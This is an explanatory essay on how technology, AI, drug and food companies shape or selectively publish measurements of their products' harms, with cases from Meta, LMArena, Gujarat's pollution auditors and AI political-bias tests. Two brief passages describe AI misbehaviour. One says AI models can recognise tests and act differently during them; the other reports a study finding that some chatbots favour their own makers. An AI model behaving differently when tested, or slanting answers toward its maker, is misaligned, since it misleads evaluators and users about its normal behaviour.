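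### The special version of Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025 Meta announced that its new AI model, Llama 4 Maverick, had taken second place on LMArena, a public leaderboard. Visitors to LMArena type in a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings, which predict how often one model will beat another:

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400))

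On LMArena, a model rated 100 points above another wins about 64 percent of their matchups. Meta reported a rating of 1,417 for its model, but noted that the rating belonged to an "experimental chat version". Meta had tuned that version for conversation, and it gave long, chatty answers with many emojis. Developers could download only the standard version, which came 32nd when LMArena tested it.

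LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was a custom version designed to appeal to voters, and tightened its rules. Meta replied that it experiments with many custom versions. Branford and Kraft report that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Meta had disclosed the special version in its announcement, but most people who saw "Llama 4 Maverick" in second place would have assumed they could use the model that had earned that rank.

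LMArena measures how much people like a model's answers, not how harmful those answers are. But in a safety test, a developer could submit a version that refuses many requests, then sell one that refuses fewer. The dispute over Google's Deep Think mode was also about which model the company had tested.

Changing the questions would not stop a company from submitting a different version of its product for testing. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) recommends tests that change every month or create their questions on the spot, because developers soon learn to do well on fixed ones. LMArena's visitors were already writing their own questions, but the results were misleading because a different version of the model answered them. A buyer can check for a substitution by putting the same questions to the tested version and the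 one on sale, if the company keeps both available.

Even when the tested and released versions are identical, newer AI models can often recognise a test and may behave differently during it. The results can then misrepresent the product's normal behaviour without any decision by the company.

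## Checking which results were published and which were not

A company can test an unaltered product properly and still mislead people by repeating the measurement and publishing only the results it likes. Checking each published figure will not reveal this selective publication, because every figure can be accurate.

Suppose strangers harass 5 percent of an app's users each month, and a survey measures this with a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of one percentage point. If the company runs the survey several times and publishes only the lowest result, then on average

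published figure = true figure − *c* × standard error

where *c* is about 1.0 for four surveys, 1.5 for ten, 1.9 for 20 and 2.2 for 50. A company that runs four surveys will typically publish 4 percent, and one that runs 20 will publish about 3.1 percent. The average of all 20 would have been far more accurate than any single survey.

### Signs of a missing result

Unpublished results often leave traces:

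- A series has a gap or an odd starting date. A reader can list the dates that each report covers and ask about any that are missing.
- The metric or the counting rule changes. According to the guide to Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report*, a regular list of the most-seen content on Facebook, since early 2022 the company has counted only links that appeared with a preview. A reader can ask for one period's figures under both rules.
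- A series stops or comes out less often. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), the company announced that it would publish its transparency reports twice a year instead of quarterly, to fit European reporting dates. It still gives separate most-viewed lists for each quarter, so in that series readers have lost speed but no data.
- A test took place but no result appeared. Court filings, registered study plans and unnamed entries on public leaderboards can reveal such tests. Meta's BEEF survey became public only through Bejar's documents.

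### Facebook's most-viewed posts

CrowdTangle, a tool that Facebook bought in 2016, showed which public posts got the most engagement (likes, comments and shares). Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at *The New York Times*, used it to publish lists of the top posts. Right-wing commentators such as Ben Shapiro and Dan Bongino usually led the lists. Roose said in CJR's *Facebook “transparency report” turns out to be anything but* (2021) that Facebook executives feared being blamed if Donald Trump was re-elected and prioritized pushing back against the lists.

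Facebook argued that engagement doesn't show what most people see. This is a reasonable objection, since a small group of keen fans can push a post up an engagement ranking. But false and misleading stories also rose to the top of rankings by reach, the number of people who saw something. Nieman Lab quotes an internal email in which CrowdTangle's chief executive, Brandon Silverman, warned that a reach ranking "isn't a total win from a comms point of view".

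In August 2021 Facebook published its first report on the most widely viewed content in the United States, which covered April to June and ranked content by reach. Stepanov (2021) wrote in *Introducing the Widely Viewed Content Report* that many of the leading pages were about pets, cooking and family. The top post was a word-search puzzle seen by more than 80 million people, according to WHYY's *Facebook reveals most viewed posts to rebut claims it’s rife with disinformation*. Facebook stressed that the most-viewed posts made up less than 0.1 percent of all views.

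Pixel Envy's *Facebook Shelved an Earlier ‘Widely Viewed Content’ Report Because It Looked Bad* notes that Facebook's published report raised a question by beginning with April rather than January. Two days after that report came out, *The New York Times* reported that Facebook had also prepared one for January to March. Executives had debated by email whether it would cause a public relations problem, and the company shelved it. Qatar Tribune republished the story as *Facebook fearing public outcry shelved earlier report on popular posts*.

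The top link in the shelved report was a newspaper story about a Florida doctor who had died two weeks after a COVID vaccination. Nearly 54 million accounts saw it, or about one in four of Facebook's 220 million American users. The story was factual and noted that nobody had found a link between the vaccine and the death, but pages that regularly post against vaccines helped spread it. Far fewer people saw the later news that the medical examiner could not tell whether the vaccine had contributed. The 19th most popular page belonged to *The Epoch Times*, a newspaper that had promoted conspiracy theories.

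Facebook's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company had held the report back because "there were key fixes to the system we wanted to make". He also admitted to "cleaning up our house a bit before we invited company", according to WHYY's *Facebook's most viewed article in early 2021 raised doubt about COVID vaccine*. He said Alex Schultz, one of the executives in the debate, had wanted to publish but eventually agreed to wait.

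Both reasons could be true, but the need for fixes is the weaker explanation. Facebook decided to release the shelved report a day after the *Times* story, so it was evidently fit to publish. On the other hand, most of the report was as harmless as its replacement, which also included an *Epoch Times* link that 44 million accounts had seen. Leaving out the first-quarter report barely changed the overall picture, but it did remove the item most likely to embarrass Facebook while the White House was accusing it of spreading vaccine misinformation.

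### The Markup's check

The Markup, an American news organisation, tested how much the ranking depended on the choice of metric. From July to September 2021, its software captured the Facebook feeds of 1,315 panellists, on average 2.6 times a day, and saved about 40 posts each time. The Markup then ranked websites once by the number of panellists who had seen at least one link to the site, as Facebook did, and once by the total number of times that links to the site had appeared.

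| Website | Panellists reached | Rank by people reached | Total views | Rank by total views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | 1,186 | 1 | 56,554 | 1 |
| NPR | 694 | 5 | 21,923 | 3 |
| *New York Times* | 628 | 10 | 17,865 | 4 |
| CNN | 658 | 9 | 9,121 | 7 |
| Daily Wire | not listed | 144 | 7,674 | 9 |
| Western Journal | not listed | 209 | 5,205 | 13 |
| ABC News | 527 | 14 | 3,856 | 20 |

The Daily Wire, which Ben Shapiro co-founded, rose 135 places when the ranking used total views, and the Western Journal, another conservative site, rose 196. They reached few people but reached them often:

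views per person = total views / people reached

The Western Journal ranked below PayPal, which reached 130 panellists, so it reached at most 130. Those panellists saw its links at least 40 times each on average over the three months, compared with about 14 times for CNN. A ranking by reach counts someone who saw a site's links 40 times the same as someone who saw them once.

The Markup concluded that sensationalist sites outperformed much of the mainstream news when repeated views were counted. The Daily Wire did outrank ABC News, but NPR, *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* were all in the top five. (The Markup's table shows the *Times* falling 14 places, though its own rankings put it up six.) The gains weren't limited to conservative sites, since MSNBC rose 52 places. The Western Journal's position depends on a small number of frequent viewers, so it might have ranked much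 lower with a different panel.

When The Markup used Facebook's metric, the panel's ranking broadly matched Facebook's. Of the 20 websites on Facebook's list, 19 were in the panel's top 39. The exception was PayPal, probably because people shared its links in private posts, which the software did not record. The rank correlation was 0.41, so about 71 percent of pairs of websites were in the same order on both lists. The Markup called this "very strong", which is generous, but chance would produce a match this good only about once in 90 tries. The dispute is therefore about Facebook's choice of metric, and there is no sign that its data were false.

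Facebook did not contest the analysis. A spokeswoman replied that the report was meant to show what the most people see, "not the content that is posted most frequently". Reach suits that purpose, which is legitimate, but someone worried about people who see the same misleading source every day needs total views. Facebook counted both and published only the ranking by reach. For rule-breaking content, it published the share of views but not the number of people who saw it. Each choice has a defence, but in both cases the company published the figure that made it look better.

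The list has since become less flattering to Meta. The second-quarter edition of Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* (2026) still ranks pages by reach, and the top page belongs to the conservative commentator David J. Harris Jr., with 139 million viewers. Newsmax, a conservative news channel, and The Other 98%, a left-wing page, are also in the top 20. Meta deserves some credit for publishing these results. But the report still covers only the United States, five years after the company said it would eventually add international data.

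### The end of CrowdTangle

Facebook broke up the team behind its CrowdTangle tool in April 2021, according to the Social Science Research Council's *Inside Facebook's Data Wars*, and later stopped accepting new users for the tool. It closed CrowdTangle on 14 August 2024, less than three months before the US presidential election. OPB's *Meta shutters tool used to fight disinformation, despite outcry* (2024) reports that the European Commission and members of both parties in Congress had warned that this was risky.

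Meta had long argued that CrowdTangle's data could be incomplete or misleading. It called the replacement, the Meta Content Library, more comprehensive, and said in *CrowdTangle* (2024) that the new tool was designed to meet new data-sharing rules and its own privacy standards. But far fewer people can use it. Tens of thousands had access to CrowdTangle, while only several hundred researchers reportedly had access to the library when Engadget published *Meta killed CrowdTangle, an ‘invaluable’ research tool*. Journalists cannot apply unless they work for a non-profit newsroom or with a research institution.

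Engadget's headline attributes the closure to inconvenient findings. The executives' reaction to Roose's lists makes this plausible, but the tool stayed available for three years after that dispute, and Meta had new legal duties to meet. Whatever the motive, the closure ended a public data series that outsiders had used to check the company's account of its own product. Better data for a few hundred approved researchers doesn't fully replace it, because many of the inconvenient findings had come from journalists.

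### Private tests on an AI leaderboard

AI developers can publish selectively by testing many versions of a model and making only one score public. Before Meta released its Llama 4 models, it privately tested 27 versions on the LMArena leaderboard. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) discovered this in *The Leaderboard Illusion* by collecting about 5,800 of the site's match-ups from January to March 2025 and working out who had made the unnamed models. Google had tested ten versions. Meta's total was 43 when a separate leaderboard for models that process images was included. The team found no private tests by academic laboratories.

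LMArena sent the private results to the developer and published scores only for models the developer released. The two sides disagree about how much a developer could gain from this. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a simulation in which testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points. A summary in the same paper still gives about 100 points for ten versions, which is inconsistent with that result. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each.

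The estimates differ mainly because LMArena counted only luck. If a model wins about half of 3,000 match-ups, its rating has a standard error of about 6.3 points. The best of 50 identical models would then come out about 2.2 standard errors, or 14 points, too high, which is close to LMArena's figure. The simulation by Singh and colleagues also allowed some versions to be better than others. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical reply to their paper, objects that the gain from real differences between versions is not an error, because helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job.

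Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of one model to the real leaderboard. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the margins of error, about 20 points each way, overlapped. This is correct, and a 17-point lead means winning only 52 percent of match-ups. But the reply does not answer the complaint, because a developer who could keep the higher score would gain several places by luck. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

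LMArena also denied favouring anyone. It said that it had published its policy in March 2024, that any developer could test as many versions as the site had room for, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025. Most of the paper's authors work at Cohere, an AI company that competes on the leaderboard, so they had an interest in criticising the rules, which they acknowledged in the paper. They count only four private Cohere versions on the main leaderboard, all part of their experiment.

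The site has since changed its name to Arena and partly fixed the problem. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a privately tested model's score is preliminary until enough people have voted on the released model. The new votes remove most of the luck in the preliminary score. But developers can still test several versions and withdraw any of them, and the public cannot see how many they tried. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Arena now sells evaluations to the developers it ranks, which gives it a new financial interest. Arena launched that service after the dispute, so this income cannot explain the original policy.

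It would be good practice for a company to test 27 versions of a product for safety and release the safest, provided that customers get that version. But if the top score was only luck, publishing it would protect nobody. To distinguish the two cases, a reader can ask how many versions the company tested and whether anyone retested the chosen one.

### The halted Facebook study

A company can also stop a study before there is a finished result to publish. In late 2019 Meta began Project Mercury, a study of how its apps affected people's well-being, news habits and political division. In 2020 its researchers worked with the survey firm Nielsen to see what happened when people stopped using Facebook. Those who stopped for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness, and compared themselves less with others, according to internal documents quoted in a court filing. *Meta Buried ‘Causal’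 Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (Insurance Journal, 2025) describes the filing, which was made by American school districts suing Meta and other platforms.

According to the filing, Meta then called off further work and did not publish the findings. Internally, it declared that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted them. At least one employee disagreed and wrote that the study "does show causal impact on social comparison", Firstpost reports. Meta says publicly that it stopped the study because its method was flawed, according to HackerNoon's *Meta accused of burying research that linked Facebook usage to teen depression*.

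The objection about media coverage has merit. People in such a study know they have stopped using Facebook, and those who have read that it is bad for them may expect to feel better and report that they do. Researchers cannot use a placebo to control for this. But Meta could have foreseen this weakness before the study began, and it could have asked people what they expected or published the findings with a warning. The filing has its own bias, since the plaintiffs chose which passages to quote. The passage about the findings also gives only the direction of the effect, not its size.

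If the account in the filing is right, Meta raised the objection after it saw an unwelcome result. Nobody can know whether it would have stopped the study over the same flaw if people had felt worse without Facebook. In the 2020 election project, Meta agreed with academics in advance to publish whatever they found, which removes this doubt. Companies rarely make such a promise about internal research.

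### What AI developers report about social impacts

Court filings expose single studies, while *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) looks for gaps across a whole industry. It covers 186 reports that developers published with new AI models and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. It scores each report on seven topics, from 0 for nothing to 3 for enough detail to understand the evaluation. The topics are bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance for different groups, environmental impact, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content.

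Developers' own reports scored an average of 0.77 and outside evaluations 2.64. Part of this gap probably exists because the team searched for outside studies by topic, so nearly all of them had something to score, whereas a developer's report got a zero for every topic it left out. The scores also measure how much detail a report gives, not how good the evaluation was.

The trend in developers' reports is easier to interpret, because the team scored them all in the same way. Combining its quarterly figures, weighted by the number of models, gives these averages:

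| Year of release | Models | All seven topics | Bias | Environmental costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 7 | 0.86 | 1.29 | 1.43 |
| 2022 | 17 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 1.71 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| 2025, to September | 47 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.23 |

Some of the fall could come from new developers who report little. But Reuel and colleagues found declines within single companies too. Meta reported detailed bias evaluations for its early Llama models but mentioned them only vaguely for the latest release in the study. The decline was uneven. The overall average fell to 0.28 in the second quarter of 2025 and recovered to 0.66 in the third, when bias reporting rose sharply. Environmental reporting kept falling.

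Some of the study's researchers had worked on models or evaluations that it covers. The scores show no obvious favouritism. Hugging Face, where three of the researchers work, averaged 0.43, compared with 1.30 for Google and 1.18 for Meta.

The team also interviewed ten people from companies and non-profits that develop models. One said that the environment had become "a touchy subject", so companies that did not want to look bad reported nothing. Another said that bias was something "we downplay" in the current political climate. These are a few anonymous opinions, but they are consistent with the numbers. Developers had previously reported their environmental impact in some detail, so a lack of methods cannot explain why they stopped. A lack of methods better explains the gaps in privacy reporting, because both interviewees and researchers lacked reliable tests.

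When a company reports no result for a test, it may have hidden a bad result or never run the test. One interviewee said that evaluations often take place only if they help sell the product, if they affect business figures, or "if regulation forces us". Outsiders can fill some of the gaps by testing a released model for bias themselves. They can't do this for working conditions, because only the developer knows whom it hired and on what terms. Only 15 of the 186 developers' reports mentioned working conditions, and outside studies hardly covered them.

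## Judging whether the company's interest moved the result

Gaps in a company's published results can show that its account is incomplete or flattering, but not why. The company may have shaped the results to suit itself, or it may have been saving money, following a convention or making a mistake.

### From a tie to a cause

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The company paid for, designed or approved the measurement | There was a risk of bias | Whether anything went wrong |
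| An outside measurement gives a different figure | One of the two is wrong, or they measure different things | Which one, and why |
| The difference favours the sponsor | Bias is more likely | Innocent causes that happen to point the same way |
| Internal records explain why staff made a choice | The company had a motive and acted on it | How far the choice moved the figure |
| An experiment changes who pays or chooses the measurer | The arrangement affects results | Whether it affected one particular figure |

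Most suspicions about technology companies get no further than the third row. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a study by X, then called Twitter, of whether fact-checking notes written by users reduce the spread of misleading posts. The company's researchers measured the fall in engagement after a note appeared and found a clear effect. But most of the sharing had already happened by then, so measuring all sharing, before and after the note, would have shown a much weaker effect. The researchers' choice made X's product look more effective. However, measuring engagement after a note appears is also the obvious way to test whether people react to it, and nobody has produced a document showing that the researchers had any other reason for doing so.

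Several choices that favour the company are stronger evidence of bias than one. If each choice were an independent coin toss, five in a row would favour the company about 3 percent of the time (0.5⁵). But real choices are seldom independent, and a critic can get five in a row by leaving out the choices that didn't favour the company.

Each innocent explanation predicts something that a reader can look for:

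| Explanation | What one would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Cost | The company took the cheap option even where it made the harm look larger |
| Privacy | The company also withheld data that would have helped its case |
| Habit | Academics make the same choice, or the company made it before it had a stake |
| Honest error | Mistakes go both ways, and the company corrects both kinds equally fast |
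| A fault in the outside measurement | The gap shrinks when the outsiders improve their method |

A company can have both innocent and self-interested reasons for the same decision. For example, it may have a sound privacy reason for withholding data and also be glad to withhold it. Meta's Ad Library documents are unusual because staff wrote down why they acted. Without such a record, a reader has to rely on evidence about the general effects of conflicts of interest, the best of which comes from factories in India.

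### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. An auditor visits three times a year, samples the waste water and the smoke, and reports the readings to the state's pollution regulator. The factory chooses and pays the auditor.

The system had formal safeguards that let the regulator strike off auditors who filed false reports and limited an audit firm to three years in a row at the same factory. But factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common type of factory. At that price, some auditors could not have been taking all the samples.

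Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. They took 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly chose about half of them for new rules, which applied for two years:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
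2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the readings.
3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

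The other factories kept the usual system. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at a sample of these factories without warning the auditors. This let the researchers compare the auditors' figures with independent ones under both sets of rules.

| Readings within the legal limit | Usual system | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| According to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| According to the colleges | 56% | 62% |
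| Falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. They did not end them.

The pattern of the false readings suggests that auditors invented them instead of sampling properly. The limit for particles in boiler smoke was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the usual system, auditors put 73 percent of factories just below it, at 75 to 100 percent of the limit. The colleges found only 19 percent in that range and 59 percent above the limit. They also found more very clean factories than the auditors had reported. An auditor who wanted only to please clients would have had no reason to make a clean factory look worse. Duflo and colleagues think it was cheaper to write down a safe number than to take a proper sample. Cost and the conflict of interest therefore both contributed, since auditors saved money by inventing readings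 and chose numbers their clients would accept.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution again and found it 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories under the new rules (a standard deviation is the typical spread of the readings). Nearly all of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the limit hardly rose, because the dirtiest factories made most of the cuts and many stayed above the limit. Those factories had the most to fear from honest reports, since the regulator mostly kept its harshest penalties, such as cutting off the electricity, for extreme violations. A few very dirty factories under the usual system account for part of the estimate, and when the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the fall shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

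### Which of the new rules mattered

Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as one package because they had too few factories to test each separately. The trial therefore cannot show that changing who pays is enough by itself.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. These firms were about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit when working under the new rules, so the difference can't be explained simply by the new rules attracting more honest firms. When the researchers compared the same firms using only readings that the colleges had repeated, the difference was in the same direction but less certain, because there were far fewer of these readings.

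Higher pay alone is also an unlikely explanation. The new fee was 21,000 rupees above the usual price, but Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the work properly cost an extra 26,000. An auditor would still have earned more by inventing the readings, unless someone checked.

There is some evidence that the checks and the accuracy pay each had an effect. Reported pollution rose by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when accuracy pay began. Firms whose readings had recently been repeated also became more accurate at factories under the usual system, presumably because they realised that someone might check there too. Neither comparison was randomised, so both are weaker evidence than the main result.

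Random assignment probably mattered as well. If factories can choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency brings an auditor more business, and occasional checks may not outweigh that incentive. Even if factories cannot choose, an auditor who is paid too little cannot afford to take the samples.

The trial covered small and medium-sized factories in one Indian state and lasted two years. Over a longer period, auditors might have learned to collude with the people who checked them. The results also do not transfer directly to a technology company, whose reputation is worth far more than a small audit firm's. But all the auditors were outsiders, and most of the false reports disappeared when the rules changed. An outside tester whom the company chooses and pays can have much the same conflict of interest as the company.

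### Company-funded drug trials

No comparable experiment exists for social media or AI. Medicine has the longest record of comparing studies that companies paid for with studies that they did not. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017), in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, combined 75 papers that had made this comparison for drugs and medical devices. They reported risk ratios:

risk ratio = share of company studies with an outcome / share of other studies with it

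Company studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent studies to report results that favoured the product, and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions. At that rate, if 50 of 100 independent studies reached a favourable conclusion, about 67 of 100 company studies would. The conclusions of company studies also agreed less often with their own results.

Lundh and colleagues looked for ordinary faults in method that could explain the difference and found none. Company studies were better at blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment. A reader who checked the studies against a list of good scientific practices would therefore have seen no warning sign.

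The result most relevant to judging a harm measurement is also the least certain. Only four of the papers compared what studies reported about a product's harms. Company studies were 1.37 times as likely as other studies to report favourable results on harm, but the margin of error ran from 0.64 to 2.93, so they could have been anywhere from about a third less likely to almost three times as likely.

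These ratios are averages over different drugs, so companies may be paying for studies that would have turned out well anyway. Scientific American's *Industry-sponsored drug trials more likely to report positive results* describes an analysis in which 85 percent of company-funded trials had positive outcomes, compared with 50 percent of government-funded ones. But the company trials tended to be at later stages of testing, when many ineffective drugs have dropped out.

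*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) gets around this problem by comparing trials that tested the same psychiatric drugs but had different sponsors. For example, Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor did better than its rival Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone paid for, but in only one of the three with other funding. Across all the drugs in the study, a drug appeared 49 percent more effective when its maker sponsored the trial than when it was tested against the same competitors without that sponsorship.

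Oostrom traced most of this difference to selective publication. Trials in which the sponsor's drug did well were more likely to be published, and adding unpublished trials removed most of the gap. The sponsorship effect was also smaller after medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance. She found no sign that sponsors had picked doses, patients or trial lengths to favour their drugs, though they could have made choices that her data do not record.

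Oostrom also found that companies test better drugs and compare them with weaker ones. This selection and selective publication both contribute to the raw difference between company trials and other trials, and only a comparison like hers can separate their effects.

### The 500 meat studies

Research on whether meat is good for people showed a much larger difference. Teimouri, Sievert and colleagues (2026), in *Is Meat Industry Affiliation Associated With Study Conclusion in Nutrition Research?*, collected 500 studies published between 2014 and 2023. They classified each study's conclusion before checking who had paid for the study or employed its authors.

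| Declared ties to the meat industry | Favourable to meat | Mixed or neutral | Unfavourable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 54 | 21 | 3 | 78 |
| Unclear | 23 | 24 | 52 | 99 |
| No | 28 | 88 | 207 | 323 |

Teimouri and colleagues summarise the table with an odds ratio. The odds of an outcome are the number of cases with it divided by the number without it, so for favourable conclusions

odds ratio = (54 / 24) / (28 / 295) ≈ 24

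After the researchers adjusted for the type and quality of the studies, the odds ratio fell to 16.4, with a margin of error from 7.5 to 35.8. They describe this as "16 times more likely", a common misreading that treats odds as chances. Before the adjustment, the chance of a favourable conclusion was 69 percent with industry ties and 9 percent without, about eight times as high. Odds and chances are nearly the same for rare outcomes but differ greatly for common ones. If a study without ties has a 9 percent chance of favouring meat, an odds ratio of 16.4 means that a study with ties has a chance of about 61 percent, roughly seven times as high.

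Even a ratio of seven or eight is too large for chance to explain. Selection could explain much of it, because the adjustment did not account for each study's research question. Suppose 70 percent of honest studies of the nutrients in meat are favourable, but only 5 percent of honest studies of meat and cancer are. A sponsor that paid only for nutrient studies would get a table much like this one without changing any results. The nutrition scholar Marion Nestle gives this kind of explanation in Food Politics' *Meat industry* (2026), where she says that food companies are unlikely to sponsor research that might find their products harmful.

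A company can also influence results by funding scientists who already hold a view that suits it, which Bak-Coleman and colleagues call "industrial selection". The scientists stay sincere and nobody tells them what to write, but the support helps them publish more, get promoted and become more prominent than colleagues who disagree. Checking whether a funded scientist is honest would therefore not detect the company's influence.

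The size of the effect also varies between reviews. *Association of Industry Sponsorship With Outcomes of Nutrition Studies* (Chartres, Fabbri and Bero, 2016) found that company-sponsored studies were more likely to favour the sponsor, but the difference was not statistically significant. The meat result should not serve as a standard discount on every company's figures.

The figures in the "unclear" row of the table may be more useful in practice. Of the studies that did not make their ties clear, 23 percent were favourable, a rate between those of the other two groups. Some probably had undeclared ties. Of the 63 studies that named the meat industry as a funder, 30 did not declare a conflict of interest.

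### Two tests of political bias in AI

In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a test of political bias in chatbots and used its own AI model to grade the responses. Both companies had an interest in the result. In July the US government had issued an executive order meant to keep "woke" AI systems out of government use, according to Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic presented its results while the Trump administration was stepping up its campaign against such systems.

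Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair approaches a topic from opposite sides, for example by requesting one argument for the Democrats' health policy and one for the Republicans'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judged whether the two answers were equally helpful, detailed and well supported, a quality the company called even-handedness.

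| Model | Maker | Even-handedness | Given its maker's standing instructions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 97% | No |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 96% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | 95% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 94% | Yes |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 89% | No |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 66% | Yes |

Two competitors' models scored higher than Claude on the test Anthropic designed, though by margins that Anthropic rightly calls very small. This is evidence against the test having been rigged to put Claude first.

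The set-up could still have helped Claude. The last column refers to the instructions that a chatbot receives before every conversation. Anthropic had recently added guidance on political balance to Claude's instructions, and it acknowledges that such instructions can noticeably change the results. GPT-5 ran without any, so its score may be too low. However, Anthropic gives a practical reason for the difference, saying that it used instructions where they were publicly available. Gemini also came first without them.

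The choice of grader is another possible source of bias. Anthropic repeated part of the test with GPT-5 as the judge, and the two graders agreed on 92 percent of the pairs, differing most over Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs that Claude failed, in which one answer was polite and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. Llama's last place therefore depends partly on whether such an answer counts as biased. That definition is debatable, but Anthropic published the disagreement along with the questions and the grader's instructions, so others can rerun the test with a different judge.

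Anthropic also made a mistake that went against its own interest. It first reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 acknowledged opposing views in 28 percent of its answers, which put the model behind Grok 4 and Llama 4. Eleven days later it corrected the figure to 35 percent, just ahead of both. A company may look harder for errors that hurt it than for errors that help it, but one correction is not enough to tell whether Anthropic does.

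The ranking is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic's interest moved the result. That interest more plausibly influenced the choice of what to measure. Anthropic trains Claude to be even-handed in the sense the test measures, so Claude had an advantage over any model whose maker had a different idea of neutrality.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) gives readers less to compare because all four models it covers are OpenAI's own. It finds that the two versions of GPT-5 had bias scores about 30 percent lower than the older models. The test had about 500 questions on 100 topics, each asked in five ways, from angrily liberal to angrily conservative. OpenAI wrote that it built the test to "test and train" its models, so part of the improvement may be specific to the test. The company did publish one awkward result, that angrily liberal questions biased the models'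 answers more than angrily conservative ones did.

OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's responses show signs of political bias. That is a percentage of all responses, including recipes and computer code. If 1 percent of responses were about politics, up to 1 percent of those could be biased under the same estimate. At about 18 billion messages a week, up to 1.8 million responses a week could be biased.

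Outside tests get different results from the companies' tests partly because they measure different things. Andrew Hall of Stanford and two co-authors found that users overwhelmingly see some of the most popular models as left-leaning, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. Promptfoo, which sells AI testing tools, reported in *Evaluating political bias in LLMs* that all four models it tested were left of centre, with Claude Opus 4 and Grok closest to neutral. These findings don't contradict Anthropic's, because a model can write equally good essays for both parties and still lean left when asked for its own opinion.

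Some outside results support the order of Anthropic's ranking. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* reports that most chatbots' safeguards against taking political sides were easy to get round, and that the exceptions were Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4. If Anthropic had tilted the ranking towards itself, one would expect Claude to do worse in outside tests than in Anthropic's own, and it does not do so here.

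### Bias in favour of the maker

Neither company's test measured whether a chatbot is biased towards the company that made it. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) tested this with 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies. The researchers asked 21 models, three from each company, to discuss the stories in 25 ways, and scored how favourable the answers were. They registered their plan in advance.

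Models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI favored their own makers over other companies. The researchers found no evidence of this bias in models from Google, Meta or Alibaba. The effect was largest for xAI, at 0.15 on a scale where 1 means that a model always defends its maker and always condemns the others. This is a modest bias that a person reading one answer would be unlikely to notice.

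The finding shows only a difference that favours the sponsor. Finke and Casper consider three explanations: the companies may have trained the models to do this, caused it by accident, or produced models that developed the behaviour without anyone intending it. An accident is plausible because a company that trains a model on its own account of its values may also teach the model its side of every dispute. The companies hold the internal records that could settle the question.

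The study has its own tie to Google, whose Gemini model selected most of the news stories and whose models showed no detectable bias. Experts and the researchers added some stories by hand, and a biased selection would not obviously help Google, because the test compares how different models treat the same stories. But repeating the test with stories chosen by another company's model would remove the doubt about the selection.

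### The case for letting companies measure

The strongest argument for company measurement is that companies have often found the harm first. Asbestos companies were among the first to notice lung disease, because their own workers had it. In the late 1970s, Exxon's scientists accurately predicted global warming. Meta's BEEF survey found harms that Meta's published statistics missed, and the internal documents Frances Haugen leaked contained research on how Instagram affected teenagers' mental health. Bak-Coleman and colleagues, critics of the industry, cite most of these cases and write that companies are often "uniquely positioned to detect harms".

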